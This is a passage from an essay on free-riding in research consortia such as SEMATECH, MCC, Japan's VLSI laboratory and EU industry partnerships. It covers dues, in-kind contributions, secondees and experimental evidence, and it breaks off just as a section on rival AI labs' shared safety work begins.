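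For *Federal Research* (1992), the US Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium. Most said the main reason they hadn't joined was that they were too small to pay the $1 million dues. An industry analyst warned that firms would have little reason to join if outsiders got similar benefits for nothing. But the ten companies generally reported little or no benefit, so free-riding probably wasn't what kept them out. The GAO suggested an associate membership that would give small firms access to part of the programme, though it wasn't sure that lower dues would attract them.

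Dues based on sales do little to encourage good work once a firm has joined, because its bill doesn't depend on its effort or the quality of the engineers it sends. SEMATECH's agreement did make it harder for members to stop paying, though. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1989), they promised full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving.

### Paying only for some projects

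A venture can also let participants contribute only to the projects they want. The Innovative Health Initiative (IHI), a partnership between the EU and health industry associations, does this through "contributing partners", which are outside organisations that put cash or their own resources into specific projects.

Subscription makes joining cheaper and helps managers see which projects members value. It works less well when members who don't subscribe can still use some of the results. Suppose a project costs $3 million and is worth $2 million each to Alder and Birch. If only subscribers get the results, each will pay $1.5 million and gain $500,000. If Birch could get half the benefit without paying, it would gain $1 million by letting Alder fund the project. But Alder won't pay $3 million alone for results worth $2 million to it, so the project never starts.

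No member is eager to fund rent or accounting, so a venture also needs a general fee. The EU and the industry side each pay half of IHI's running costs in cash, but the industry associations don't pay equal amounts. A 2025 budget lists €965,462 from the drug companies' association for the current programme, €490,231 from the medical imaging association and €15,000 from the biotechnology association (Innovative Health Initiative, 2025).

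### Matching public money

Public matching makes membership more attractive because each dollar of dues buys more research. It may still be too little to make a member contribute voluntarily, as a formula from Irwin and Klenow shows:

useful research = a member's own research + (1 + λ) × θ × all members' contributions

Here λ is the government's payment for each dollar that members contribute, and θ is how useful a dollar of the consortium's research is to the member compared with a dollar of the member's own research.

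SEMATECH had fourteen members, and the government roughly matched their money, so λ was about 1. Suppose θ is 0.1. If only one member contributes a dollar, it gets 20 cents' worth of useful research, so it would rather spend the dollar in its own laboratory. If all fourteen contribute a dollar each, every member gets $2.80 worth. Irwin and Klenow conclude that when members join to share research costs, the consortium needs a compulsory minimum contribution, because otherwise firms would contribute almost nothing.

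Before the Department of Defense released its share of SEMATECH's funding, an independent accountant had to certify how much members had paid. By July 1989, the consortium had received about $143 million from members and $142 million from the department's research agency.

The law also counted help from state and local governments towards the 50% limit on public money. The University of Texas had provided a site and buildings, so the members planned to match the amortised value of the site and buildings, which is their cost spread over the years of use.

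IHI's rules allow the members' side to contribute staff and equipment. In calls where applicants submit a full proposal at the start, industry and contributing partners must supply at least 45% of a project's eligible costs, according to a meeting note by Čechmanová (2026). On a €10 million project, that is €4.5 million. If the members supply staff and equipment that cost them €4.5 million but are worth only €2 million to the project, the public may still pay €5.5 million. The accounts will then show €10 million, but the project will have only €7.5 million worth of useful resources.

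### Putting a price on staff and equipment

An in-kind contribution is staff time, equipment, data or materials provided instead of cash. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025), the EU's research partnerships with industry calculate a company's in-kind contribution by taking the eligible costs of its work on a project and subtracting any public funding for that work. If Alder spends €1 million on chemists and equipment and receives €300,000 in public funding, its contribution is €700,000.

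The partnership records a contribution in its accounts once the costs are certified and it has validated them. The European Commission's audit service later checks a sample of projects, and the Court of Auditors examines the partnership's accounts and some of its payments.

US practice is similar. The Defense Department's grant regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, refer to government-wide rules for valuing and documenting in-kind contributions from third parties. Those rules, in section 200.306 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, value borrowed equipment at a fair rent and a lent employee at normal pay plus benefits and overheads, as long as the employee uses the skills they are normally paid for.

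Costs and rents can be poor guides to what a project needs. Suppose Birch lends a spray tester that it bought for $500,000 last year and no longer wants, while Alder lends an old salt-water tank that it wrote off long ago. If the venture credits depreciation, Birch gets a large credit and Alder gets none, even if the chemists use the tank every day and never use the spray tester. A fair rent would give Alder some credit, but Birch would still get credit for the unused tester.

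Technology is even harder to value. AT&T gave SEMATECH a manufacturing process for memory chips, along with temporary staff and partly finished wafers. This helped the consortium start quickly, but AT&T considered the process proprietary, so SEMATECH couldn't share the details with other members. Crediting AT&T for what it had spent developing the process would have overstated what the others received.

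### What EU partnerships have counted

IHI's budget for 2021 to 2027 is €2.4 billion. Half comes from the EU, €1 billion from industry members and €200 million from contributing partners. By the end of 2024, the private side had reported only €63 million, or 5% of its target. Other partnerships' figures look very different:

| Partnership, 2021–2027 programme | Private target | Validated by end of 2024 | Reported but not validated | Share of target reported |
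|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHI | €1,200 million | €11 million | €52 million | 5% |
| Clean Hydrogen | €1,015 million | €1,438 million | €720 million | 213% |
| EuroHPC (supercomputing) | €900 million | €0 | €3 million | 0.3% |

These percentages are weak evidence of who is free-riding, because IHI's projects started slowly and companies report costs only after doing the work. Under IHI's previous programme, private members promised in-kind contributions of €1,510 million. By the end of 2024 they had reported €1,387 million, of which €1,242 million was validated. They had also paid €41 million in cash.

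EuroHPC's problem stems partly from its own rules. Under its previous programme, companies could make in-kind contributions only through innovation grants, which made up about 30% of its grant activity. The European Court of Auditors expects EuroHPC to miss the new target unless it changes either the target or its funding arrangements.

Clean Hydrogen's total is high because nearly all of it comes from "additional activities", which are members' spending on work that supports the partnership's aims but isn't part of the projects it funds. A company could count a hydrogen plant it would have built anyway. The auditors don't audit this spending, and they warn that it may do less for the programme because it doesn't go through the same competitive selection as the funded projects. IHI limits such activities to 40% of private members' in-kind contributions.

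The Court approved the accounts and payments of every partnership, but it found recurring mistakes in staff costs. Some organisations miscalculated hourly rates or included overheads in them, and some reported subcontractors as staff. The Court checked four transactions at IHI and found one error that affected the amount claimed, caused by ineligible staff costs and wrong exchange rates. IHI estimated an error rate of 3.6% in its spending under the previous programme, or 1.8% after corrections.

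These errors mostly concern costs that the EU reimbursed, but members calculate their in-kind contributions from the same kinds of records. Even a perfect audit would confirm only a chemist's hours and salary, not the chemist's ability.

### Equal credit for unequal researchers

Suppose a venture takes $200,000 off a member's dues for each researcher it lends for a year. Alder lends a chemist whose work is worth $1 million a year to Alder, and Birch lends one whose work is worth $150,000 a year to Birch. Both firms would pay their chemists' salaries anyway. The accounts show two equal contributions, but Alder has lost $800,000 and Birch has gained $50,000. If Alder also has a chemist whose work is worth only $150,000 a year to it, it would be $850,000 better off lending that one next time.

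Alder may still send the weaker chemist even if it gets a share of the results. Suppose the stronger chemist would add $3 million to the value of the results and the weaker one $400,000, and Alder gets a quarter. Including the credit, Alder loses $50,000 by sending the stronger chemist and gains $150,000 by sending the weaker one. The members as a group would gain a net $2 million from the stronger chemist and $250,000 from the weaker one.

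Crediting actual salaries narrows the gap a little. If the stronger chemist earns $300,000 and the weaker one $150,000, Alder gains $50,000 by sending the stronger and $100,000 by sending the weaker. Alder would send the stronger chemist if the credit equalled what each was worth to it, but only Alder knows that figure, and it would exaggerate it.

SEMATECH's treatment of secondees, employees lent by members for a fixed period, had the same weakness. SEMATECH reimbursed members for their secondees' salaries but not for the value of the work the companies lost. However, a member's dues generally determined how many people it could send, so a place at SEMATECH was a benefit as well as a burden. Secondees were supposed to bring technology home, which gave companies some reason to send people who could understand it.

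### Can better rules fix this?

The agreement could name Alder's best chemist, so that Alder couldn't quietly send someone else at the start. But the chemist might resign or be promoted, so the agreement has to allow replacements, and Alder can invent a reason to make one. Birch also has to know who Alder's best chemist is.

A named chemist might still spend most of the week at Alder, so the members could require a minimum share of working time on the venture. A high minimum also prevents Alder from lending ten people for half a day a week each and counting them as one researcher. But Alder can still have the chemist work on its own problems and record the hours as joint research. SEMATECH made this harder by bringing secondees to Austin, typically for two years, although secondees can still work for their home firm remotely.

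The consortium could insist on approving each person. SEMATECH looked for people with five to ten years' relevant experience who were in the top 10% to 15% of their field, and its managers read their résumés and interviewed them. Its employment manager told GAO that it had rejected only a handful. That could mean that the candidates were good, or that the managers, some of whom were secondees themselves, didn't like turning away a paying member's staff. Even if the consortium has to approve each person, Alder doesn't have to nominate its best chemist.

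Crediting members for delivered results avoids having to judge people. In 1990, SEMATECH began using a master list of what each project had to deliver and when, with milestones such as delivering a machine or finishing its tests. GAO describes the list as a way to manage projects, not to credit members, but a venture could use a similar list for both.

As with drug milestones, the credit might have to be very large. Suppose the stronger chemist has a 40% chance of delivering a result within a year and the weaker one 10%. Sending the stronger chemist costs Alder an extra $850,000. Leaving aside Alder's share of the results, the credit for success would have to exceed $2.8 million for Alder to gain by sending the stronger chemist. Members would also compete for the easy tasks, deliver work that barely passes, and lose interest in helping with each other's milestones.

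If a venture requires its members to contribute cash, as ventures that outsource their research do, members cannot send weak staff instead. But a firm may still argue about which of its sales count towards its dues, and $200,000 may not be enough to hire a chemist as good as Alder's best.

Letting members choose between cash and people can be worse than requiring either. If members can pay $200,000 instead of lending a researcher, Alder will pay and keep its best chemist, while Birch will send the one worth $150,000. The venture gets money from firms that could have lent excellent researchers and people from firms that had nobody better to send. If the payment were $1 million, Alder would no longer save money by keeping its best chemist, but only if the consortium also approves the people it receives. Otherwise Alder could send its weakest chemist and owe nothing.

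## Do companies send their best researchers, and whom do those researchers serve?

Companies that can choose whom to lend tend to lend researchers they can spare. MCC's members did so in the 1980s, while SEMATECH and a Japanese chip laboratory seem to have received better people. Researchers on loan must also consider their home firm, which decides their pay and promotion, and perhaps a rival that might offer a better job.

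### Who came to MCC

MCC's founders expected that their hardest task would be getting results from the consortium to its members. They planned for members to lend researchers for several years, after which the researchers would return to their companies and explain their work to their colleagues.

MCC's members wouldn't part with their best researchers. Bobby Inman, MCC's first head, told Bivens (1985), "There is always a tendency to send who's available, not who's best." He added that some firms had "undoubtedly" offered their best researchers money to stay.

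Inman stalled, rejected many of the nominees and then hired elsewhere. In early 1985, outsiders made up about 60% of MCC's 188 researchers and six of its seven project directors. For 1986, Cassiman reports that about 65% came from other companies and 20% from universities and government laboratories, which leaves 15% from members. Inman later told Texas Monthly that 90% of the researchers MCC hired came from outside.

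The outsiders were well qualified. In 1986, 46% of MCC's scientists had doctorates, and those with doctorates averaged 15 years of research experience. Nine in ten researchers who received an offer after visiting MCC accepted it. About 3% left each year during the first five years, compared with 10% at an average American company.

Cassiman argues that shared ownership made MCC attractive to researchers because it gave them more freedom. Suppose a researcher proposes a project, and a review costing $1 million would find another worth $4 million more to the owners. A single owner would pay for the review and overrule the researcher. If ten firms own the laboratory equally, each would gain only $400,000 from the review, so none pays for it and the researcher keeps the project. The members free-ride on each other's supervision, but this can leave them better off if the resulting freedom attracts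 good enough researchers.

Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that the founders may have held back their best people because they feared those researchers would reveal more than they learned. Inman's account doesn't depend on that fear, since a firm may need its best people for its own work. If the problem is lost work, the consortium can compensate the firm, but a firm that fears leaks will want the consortium to choose research further from the firm's own products. Some members apparently paid researchers to stay at their own firms, which fits both explanations.

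Some members may also have had few suitable people to lend. MCC wanted scientists for long-range research, and Cassiman thinks such scientists were scarce throughout the industry.

### Reports that nobody read

MCC got good researchers by hiring outsiders, but that left few who would take results back to the member companies. MCC sent written reports instead, and Inman soon learned that members weren't reading them. When someone did, it was often a fairly junior employee. David Gibson, who co-wrote a book about MCC, described a reader in Dallas who wanted to talk to the researchers but couldn't get the money for a two-day trip to Austin, even though companies paid millions to take part.

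Laszlo Belady, who ran MCC's software division, said that members sometimes sent a researcher to MCC to review the work when they should have sent a development engineer. The researcher would wonder why the company was giving MCC money that could have gone to its own laboratory. The computer company NCR was an exception, and regularly sent scientists to look for technology it could use.

MCC's researchers also knew too little about the members. Jerry Werner, who ran technology transfer for the chip-design programme, recalled that the members were reluctant to describe their problems in detail because they competed with each other. From 1985 to 1988, 70% of that programme's software used LISP, a programming language that no member adopted. An engineer on loan from a member might have warned the researchers, though many people at the time expected LISP to succeed.

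Some useful work left MCC altogether. Katherine Hammer developed software there for moving data between databases, but none of the companies that had sponsored the work wanted to sell it. Hammer left in 1990 to run a company that sold it, and the company made $3.5 million in its first full year of sales.

Staffing was only part of the problem. Several members were losing their mainframe business and had less to spend on research, and MCC had planned for large computers just as the industry was moving to small ones. Most of the people MCC hired from outside its member firms came from industry and knew how companies worked, but they lacked colleagues inside the member firms who would respond to them.

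The direct hires had no home firm to favour, but they weren't necessarily loyal to the members either, as many had come for the freedom and the research money. After Inman left, the members gave authority over MCC to their division managers, who pushed for results within one to three years. Turnover rose to 20%, then to 30% in 1990 under Craig Fields, who began evaluating each programme as a separate profit centre.

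Turnover fell to about 17% after MCC encouraged researchers to start companies based on work the members didn't want. But researchers then began to assume their work would end up in a start-up, and MCC's spokesman said this affected the direction of some projects. Fields resigned in 1994, and the next head, John McRary, wanted to go back to borrowing many staff from members, citing SEMATECH as an example of how well this could work.

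### How good were SEMATECH's secondees?

SEMATECH aimed to fill half of its technical posts with secondees, typically for two years. In September 1989, 181 secondees held 51% of the posts in its operating divisions, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). By March 1991 the share had risen to 63%, or 212 of 336, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991).

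At least some members seem to have chosen carefully. A manager on loan from one company told GAO that the company screened seven applicants for every one it sent for an interview. GAO also looked at 20 randomly chosen secondees' files. Sixteen contained interview ratings, and ten of those included at least one rating of "outstanding". Five of the six secondees who had ratings but no "outstanding" had arrived in late 1988 or January 1989, when SEMATECH was expanding quickly.

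In 1991, GAO interviewed seven executives from member companies who sat on SEMATECH's technical advisory board. Five rated the secondees' quality as high or very high for the work they had to do. The other two commented only on their own companies' secondees, whom they rated highly.

These executives were partly grading their own companies, and neither they nor the interviewers rated the secondees against colleagues who stayed at the member companies. The ratings are decent evidence that members sent good people, but not that they sent their best.

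There is better evidence that secondees helped members use the results. Five of the seven executives said secondees were the most effective way to bring technology home, while one preferred workshops and seminars and another written reports. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) noted that members would also be able to consult their secondees about particular problems while they were still in Austin.

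### Why SEMATECH did better than MCC

Advanced Micro Devices, Motorola and Digital Equipment helped found MCC and later joined SEMATECH, so the difference probably had more to do with the consortia than with how generous the companies were.

MCC and SEMATECH were both responses to Japanese competition. MCC's founders feared a computer that Japan was still planning to build. By the time SEMATECH started, American companies had already lost much of their market to Japanese chipmakers. Intel lost a significant amount of money in 1986, as its co-founder Gordon Moore recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*.

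SEMATECH also worked on problems closer to its members' daily business than MCC did. Its members all needed better manufacturing equipment, so an engineer could return with something the factory could use, while a researcher returning from MCC might bring an idea that needed years of further work. SEMATECH's members therefore had more to gain by sending good people, and they could share much of this work without revealing the designs of their next products.

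Public money, which MCC lacked in its early years, may have helped SEMATECH recruit members. Clark McFadden, who introduced the discussion in which Moore spoke, thought the government's involvement made most companies feel they couldn't risk being left out. But this better explains why a company would join than which researchers it would send.

Senior executives at the member companies seem to have made more difference to staffing than SEMATECH's own leaders did. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that the executives' involvement encouraged technical employees to apply. SEMATECH itself had no full-time leader at first, according to Moore.

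The kind of work is probably the most important difference, because it affects both what a company gains and what it risks by sending a good researcher. But the two consortia differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

### A laboratory that asked for people by name

Japan's Very Large Scale Integration project ran from 1976 to 1980 and put researchers from five competing companies into one laboratory. According to Sakakibara's *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983), the manager, Yasuo Tarui, made a list of researchers based on their academic performance and asked the companies to lend them, rather than relying on the companies' nominations.

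Choosing researchers from a list works only if the person making the list knows the field. Tarui, who was on loan from a government laboratory, was a pioneer of Japanese semiconductor research and already knew the core group of about 20 researchers. But a list based on academic performance could still have missed the companies' best production engineers. The companies also had a reason to cooperate, since interest-free government loans covered 43% of the project's cost.

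The joint laboratory worked on basic and common problems. Separate laboratories, each serving two or three of the companies, handled applied work, so the companies didn't have to share everything. In the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, Tarui names the joint laboratory's choice of topics as one reason for the project's success.

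About 100 researchers worked in the laboratory, and most stayed for the full four years. Tarui thought that working together full time gradually gave them the loyalty that comes from "eating from the same rice cooker". Most of the project's patent applications had only one inventor, while 25% listed several inventors from the same company and 16% listed inventors from different companies. So about two in five of the applications with several inventors involved more than one company.

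### Working for two employers

A researcher seconded to a consortium takes instructions from it but depends on the home firm for promotion, and the two may want different things. In SEMATECH's early days, one engineer's company told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", according to the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*.

Secondees may also want to impress the rivals they work with. Economists say that people have career concerns when they work hard now to persuade future employers that they are able. Holmstrom, who proved the theorem about teams, also developed the standard model of this behaviour. In a simple version, an employer updates its estimate of a researcher's value like this:

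new estimate = old estimate + w × (result − expected result), where w = v / (v + s)

Here v measures how uncertain the employer is about the researcher's ability, and s measures how much luck and poor information affect the results the employer sees. Both are variances, so only their relative size matters.

Suppose Alder lends a chemist to a laboratory it shares with Birch. Both firms think the chemist is worth $300,000 a year, and the chemist then produces results worth $100,000 more than expected. Alder knows its own chemist well, so v is 1, but it hears about the work only through occasional reports, so s is 9. Alder raises its estimate by a tenth of the extra $100,000, to $310,000.

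Birch knew less about the chemist at the start, so v is 3, but one of its own chemists works at the next bench, so s is also 3. Birch raises its estimate by half the difference, to $350,000. It can now offer the chemist up to $40,000 a year more than Alder thinks the chemist is worth.

William Spencer, a former head of SEMATECH, similarly said that secondees needed a promotion, a bonus or some other recognition when they returned. Otherwise the best, who were known throughout the industry, tended to leave for other companies. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that good jobs for returning secondees also help to recruit the next group.

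SEMATECH didn't hire secondees permanently unless their companies agreed. Otherwise members would have been reluctant to send good people, and the people they sent wouldn't have taken the technology back to their companies. The rule didn't stop members from hiring each other's secondees.

The evidence on what happened to returning secondees is thin but fairly encouraging. GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 who returned between June 1990 and May 1991. Thirteen said their time at SEMATECH had been valuable or very valuable for their careers at their companies, and almost all said they would have gone again. These answers are opinions rather than promotion records, and they exclude anyone who had quit.

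An earlier count includes people who quit. By June 1989, 41 secondees had left SEMATECH:

| What happened | Secondees |
|---|---|
| Completed the assignment and returned | 12 |
| Belonged to the start-up team in California and didn't want to move | 9 |
| Had come only temporarily | 8 |
| Retired or resigned from the home firm | 8 |
| Went back because they didn't fit in | 3 |
| Left early for a post at the home firm | 1 |

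The figure of eight retirements and resignations out of 41 doesn't separate people who retired from people who joined a competitor. It may also look high because SEMATECH was less than two years old, and most secondees who were going to complete a normal assignment hadn't yet done so.

A promotion on return can also reward the wrong behaviour. If Alder promotes its chemist for bringing home Birch's ideas, the chemist has an incentive to spend the two years listening and taking notes. Helping Birch solve a problem would do nothing for the chemist's career at Alder, unless the laboratory reports on each person's contribution and Alder takes the report seriously.

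The chance of a job at Birch, by contrast, encourages a chemist to work hard, because a chemist can impress Birch by solving problems in front of its staff. If the two firms agreed not to hire each other's secondees, Alder would be more willing to lend its best chemist, but the chemist would have less reason to work hard on the joint project.

### Secondees, direct hires or a mix

The three consortia used different staffing models:

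| Model | Talent | Loyalty | Getting results to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly secondees (Japan's VLSI laboratory) | Good, since the manager asked for people by name | Divided, though four years together helped | People could take results home |
| Mostly direct hires (MCC) | Good while researchers had freedom and money | Mainly to their own research and careers | Poor, since members often ignored reports |
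| A mix (SEMATECH) | Good, by the members' own ratings | Divided for the secondees | Good, mainly through the secondees |

A weaker researcher can be worth more to a member than a stronger one whose work the member is less likely to use. Suppose a direct hire produces results that would be worth $3 million a year to Alder, but Alder has only a 20% chance of using them. A chemist on secondment from Alder produces results that would be worth $1 million a year, with a 70% chance of use. On average, two direct hires are worth $1.2 million a year to Alder and two secondees $1.4 million. One of each is worth $2.8 million if the secondee can bring back both sets of results with the same 70% chance of use, so Alder needs to send someone who understands the direct hire's work.

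A consortium that can hire outsiders can also more easily turn down weak nominees. Bivens reports that MCC's outside hires gave Inman leverage over the members. Some members worried that these hires would reduce their influence, which gave them a reason to offer better people.

Permanent staff also provide continuity. If SEMATECH's 212 secondees each stayed two years, about 100 would leave every year. If a newcomer needs six months to become useful, learning the job takes up a quarter of a two-year stay but only an eighth of a four-year stay. However, a longer absence can weaken secondees' ties to colleagues at their own company. One SEMATECH member chose secondees who had been with the company for about five years, so that they had a network to return to.

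The best mix of staff depends on the research. Secondees bring their companies' priorities into the laboratory, which helps when the work is close to what members do in their factories. Long-range research needs people who may care more about choosing their own projects, and MCC lost many such researchers when its members began asking for quick results.

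## How much do members of working consortia free-ride, and what makes them contribute?

In one large research consortium, partners judged that a typical member performed about one point below its potential on a seven-point scale. Fonti, Maoret and Whitbred (2017), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Party Alliances*, found that members held back less when they saw similar organisations cooperating, and more when they thought the consortium was doing very badly or very well. Few other researchers have measured how much effort partners withhold once an alliance is running.

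### Partners who rated each other

The consortium had 40 members and did early-stage research on designing, making and using machine tools. Universities led the projects, firms contributed money and feasibility studies, and government agencies supplied expertise and facilities. The members shared the results and could leave at any time.

Fonti and colleagues interviewed the person who managed each member's part in the consortium, usually for about an hour by phone. After dropping two members with missing data, they had 9 universities, 21 firms and 8 agencies.

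Each interviewee gave the other members they knew two ratings on a scale from 1 (extremely poor) to 7 (extremely good), first for how well the member could perform and then for how well it did perform. The free-riding score is the first rating minus the second, so a member rated 6 and then 4 scores 2. The 322 scores ranged from 0 to 4 and averaged 1.10.

This method doesn't penalise a small member for having little to give, but it misses a member that held back from the start. If Alder lends three mediocre chemists and nobody knows it has better ones, its partners may rate both its potential and its performance at 4, for a score of zero, while a member that worked hard on an unlucky project could score 2. The average of 1.10 is therefore a rough guide to how disappointed the partners were, and it can't be converted into hours or dollars.

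### When the consortium seems to be failing or thriving

Interviewees also rated the potential and actual performance of the whole consortium. Free-riding was lowest among members who thought the consortium was slightly less effective than average. The published estimates imply that free-riding scores were about 0.4 points higher among members with the lowest opinion of the consortium, and about 0.5 points higher among those with the highest opinion.

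Fonti and colleagues suggest that members who think a consortium is failing don't want to waste resources on it or do other people's work, while those who think it is thriving may decide it can manage without them.

The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether members' views of the consortium's success affected their contributions or the reverse. A member that has contributed little might call the consortium a failure to excuse itself. To test this, the researchers asked 677 people online to imagine belonging to an alliance, randomly varied how well it was doing, and asked how much they would invest. The answers followed the same pattern, but investment fell less at the successful end than the survey suggested. The evidence that failure discourages members is therefore stronger than the evidence that success makes them complacent.

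### The influence of similar members

To measure what members thought of their peers, Fonti and colleagues showed interviewees three boxes representing universities, firms and agencies. The interviewees drew lines to show who worked together and rated each line from 1 to 7. For example, if a firm rated firms' collaboration with universities at 3, with agencies at 3 and with one another at 6, its average rating of its peers was 4.

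Each extra point on this average went with a free-riding score about 0.13 points lower. A member whose view of its peers was one standard deviation above the mean therefore scored about 0.2 points lower on free-riding. A second online experiment, with 202 people, found an effect of similar size.

Members' high opinions of the consortium and of their peers have opposite effects on free-riding. The effects almost cancel out when both opinions are one standard deviation above average. The researchers calculate that free-riding would rise by a third of a standard deviation if both were two standard deviations above average, but no member gave ratings that high.

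Both effects are modest. Adding them raised the share of the variation in scores that the analysis explained from 36.7% to 39.5%. Some simpler facts about a member mattered about as much. Members that received equipment or other in-kind help scored about 0.3 points lower, perhaps because they felt obliged to give something back, or because the consortium helped those that already contributed.

Evidence from one consortium can show that these patterns occur, but not how common they are. Fonti and colleagues say that rivalry wasn't an issue in this consortium because it worked on basic technology, so the results may understate how much competitors would hold back. Its members had also belonged for about three years on average, and the phone survey would have missed any that had already left because they found the others lazy.

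### How SEMATECH's members came to contribute

In *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995) report that SEMATECH's members developed a norm of contributing even though they were competitors. The study drew on observations of the consortium at work, interviews and archives. It used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the evidence instead of testing a prediction.

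"Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry: SEMATECH and the Semiconductor Industry" (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) describes the consortium's early disorder and ambiguity, and the growth of a "moral community" in which people and firms contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate or specific return. The founders and others also changed the consortium's practices to encourage cooperation.

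A common enemy seems to have helped. *Transforming an industry in crisis* (Beyer and Browning, 1999) describes how the industry's leaders presented its future as a struggle for survival against an unprincipled adversary. Many of the people involved also already knew each other. The first chapter of *Sematech* (Browning and Shetler, 2000) is titled "Long-Established Relations Drive Cooperation".

SEMATECH's members were wary of each other at first. William Spencer, its former head, recalled in a National Academies Press account that solving problems together showed them what they could gain.

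Some of this could be hindsight. SEMATECH had lasted eight years by 1995, and people who know that a venture survived may remember more generosity and less squabbling than there was. Observation and documents from the time are less prone to this bias. Government auditors counted the secondees in 1989 and 1991, so members were clearly lending people while the outcome was uncertain.

Why they did so is harder to know, because their funding commitments, the government's matching money and the pressure from Japanese rivals could all have played a part. A firm that expects no immediate return may still expect one later. For example, a chipmaker that helps a supplier fix a machine may be able to buy a better machine next year. Browning and colleagues don't measure how much the norm added to what self-interest and the contract would have produced.

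### Investment under different sharing rules

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in a real consortium. In *Collaborating to Compete* (2000), Amaldoss, Meyer and colleagues studied two alliances competing for the same market. Each partner decided how much of its own money to invest, and the partners in the winning alliance divided the profit either equally or in proportion to their investments.

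Suppose Alder invests $3 million and Birch $1 million in a product that earns $12 million. If they split the earnings equally, each firm gets $6 million. If they split them in proportion to investment, Alder gets $9 million and Birch $3 million, and each has more reason to invest because investing more increases its share.

The theory predicts that the sharing rule matters when partners develop separate versions of a product in parallel. It should matter little when they pool their resources in one version and the market is large, because winning then justifies a large investment under either rule. In two laboratory experiments, average investment was close to these predictions. The sharing rule made no difference to partners who pooled resources for a large prize, and partners working in parallel invested less than those who pooled.

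When the prize was small, people invested more than the theory predicted, possibly out of concern for their partners. Investment also varied widely between individuals, so the theory predicts the average partner's investment better than any particular partner's.

The players invested money, which is much easier to enter in a formula than a chemist's attention.

### Does it help to know that a partner is watching?

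Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2021), in *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?*, put 176 students into pairs for 15 rounds of a game about teamwork. In each round, each student chose high or low effort. They earned £8 each if both chose high and £2 each if both chose low. If only one chose high, that student got nothing and the other got £10. Students received their earnings from one round chosen at random.

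One student in each pair chose first, and the other could sometimes see that choice before making their own. In some versions the second student decided whether to look, and in others the computer decided. The first student either learned at the end of the round whether the second student had seen their choice, or never found out. Both always learned what the other had chosen.

The table shows how often students chose high effort:

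| Who decided whether the partner looked | First student found out | First student never found out |
|---|---|---|
| The partner | 74% | 62% |
| The computer | 69% | 50% |

The partner saw the first choice in about four rounds out of five in every version. The gap between 69% and 50% therefore compares open monitoring with hidden monitoring, and doesn't show what would happen without monitoring. There were also only 17 pairs in each version, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five even if it made no difference whether the first student found out.

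The evidence is stronger when the rows are combined. Students chose high effort 72% of the time with open monitoring and 58% with hidden monitoring. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eighteen. In an analysis of every round, open monitoring raised the chance that both students chose high effort by 16 percentage points.

Drouvelis and colleagues think open monitoring helps because it shows people what kind of partner they have. A partner who chooses to look probably plans to match what they see, so working hard is safer. In line with this, students who moved first were about 18 percentage points more likely to choose high effort after their partner had chosen to look. The researchers saw no similar difference when a computer decided whether the partner would look.

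But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between open and hidden monitoring was at least as large when a computer decided whether to look, and a computer's decision reveals nothing about the partner. The experiment gives some reassurance to a consortium that fears its members will resent open checks on their work, since the students showed no sign of working less because of them.

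The students in this game also knew after every round exactly who had slacked, whereas in research Birch may never know. Theory suggests that monitoring may not help partners who can't punish the slacking they see.

### Which remedies have support?

The most direct evidence is for making members' contributions visible. Students usually responded to high effort with high effort, and members of the machine-tool consortium held back less when they thought their peers were collaborating. But the students also responded to low effort with low effort at least 80% of the time, so publishing everyone's contributions may encourage slacking if many members are doing little. A consortium might do better to start by publicising good work.

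In the machine-tool consortium, universities seemed to follow the example of other universities, even those on different projects. A report on what other universities had done might therefore influence them more than a total for the whole consortium. Fonti and colleagues also suggest small rewards for all members of one type, such as extra places at workshops.

The evidence that respected peers encourage members to contribute is weaker than the evidence for similar peers, because participants in the machine-tool study did not rate how much they respected anyone. At SEMATECH, industry leaders appear to have set an example, but they also controlled budgets and promotions, so others may have followed them for that reason rather than out of respect.

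**Early successes** plausibly encourage members to contribute, but this is hard to prove because a consortium whose members work hard will also have more successes. The online experiment provides the best evidence, because the researchers decided how well the imaginary alliance was doing. IESE's *Preventing free-riding* (2018) advises managers to consider disbanding an alliance that is doing badly, before poor results and free-riding make each other worse.

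Fonti and colleagues suggest that when an alliance is doing well, managers should play down its success, even by spreading rumours. This seems a bad idea, because it relies on the complacency effect, which was weaker in the experiment, and because members who discovered the trick would have good reason to stop trusting the managers.

**Small groups** have mainly theoretical support, because neither the field studies nor these experiments compared groups of different sizes. If Alder and Birch are the only members, Alder can respond to Birch's slacking by doing less itself, and Birch will notice. In a consortium of forty, Alder may not know who slacked, and Birch may not notice Alder's response. A large consortium could get some of the benefit by dividing its work among small teams.

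The last round of the students' game gives some evidence that **repeated dealings** encourage effort, because nobody had any future cooperation left to protect. When the computer decided who looked, high effort fell to 47% with open monitoring and 35% with hidden monitoring, well below the averages for the whole game, but it barely fell when the partner decided. Companies at SEMATECH also had long relationships before they cooperated there, though those that had fallen out over the years presumably didn't join.

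The last-round drop complicates the use of deadlines. A deadline can stop partners from waiting for one another, but it also means they know when good behaviour will stop benefiting them. A fixed end date is safer if the members expect to work together again on another project.

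## What have rival AI labs put into shared safety work so far?

Rival AI labs have put money, information, access to some of their models and part of their researchers' time into shared safety work. No lab is publicly known to have lent a senior researcher to a joint project full time, the way SEMATECH's members lent their engineers. An AI lab here means a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Safety work means research and testing to stop those models from causing serious harm, whether or not someone misuses them.

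### Money and information

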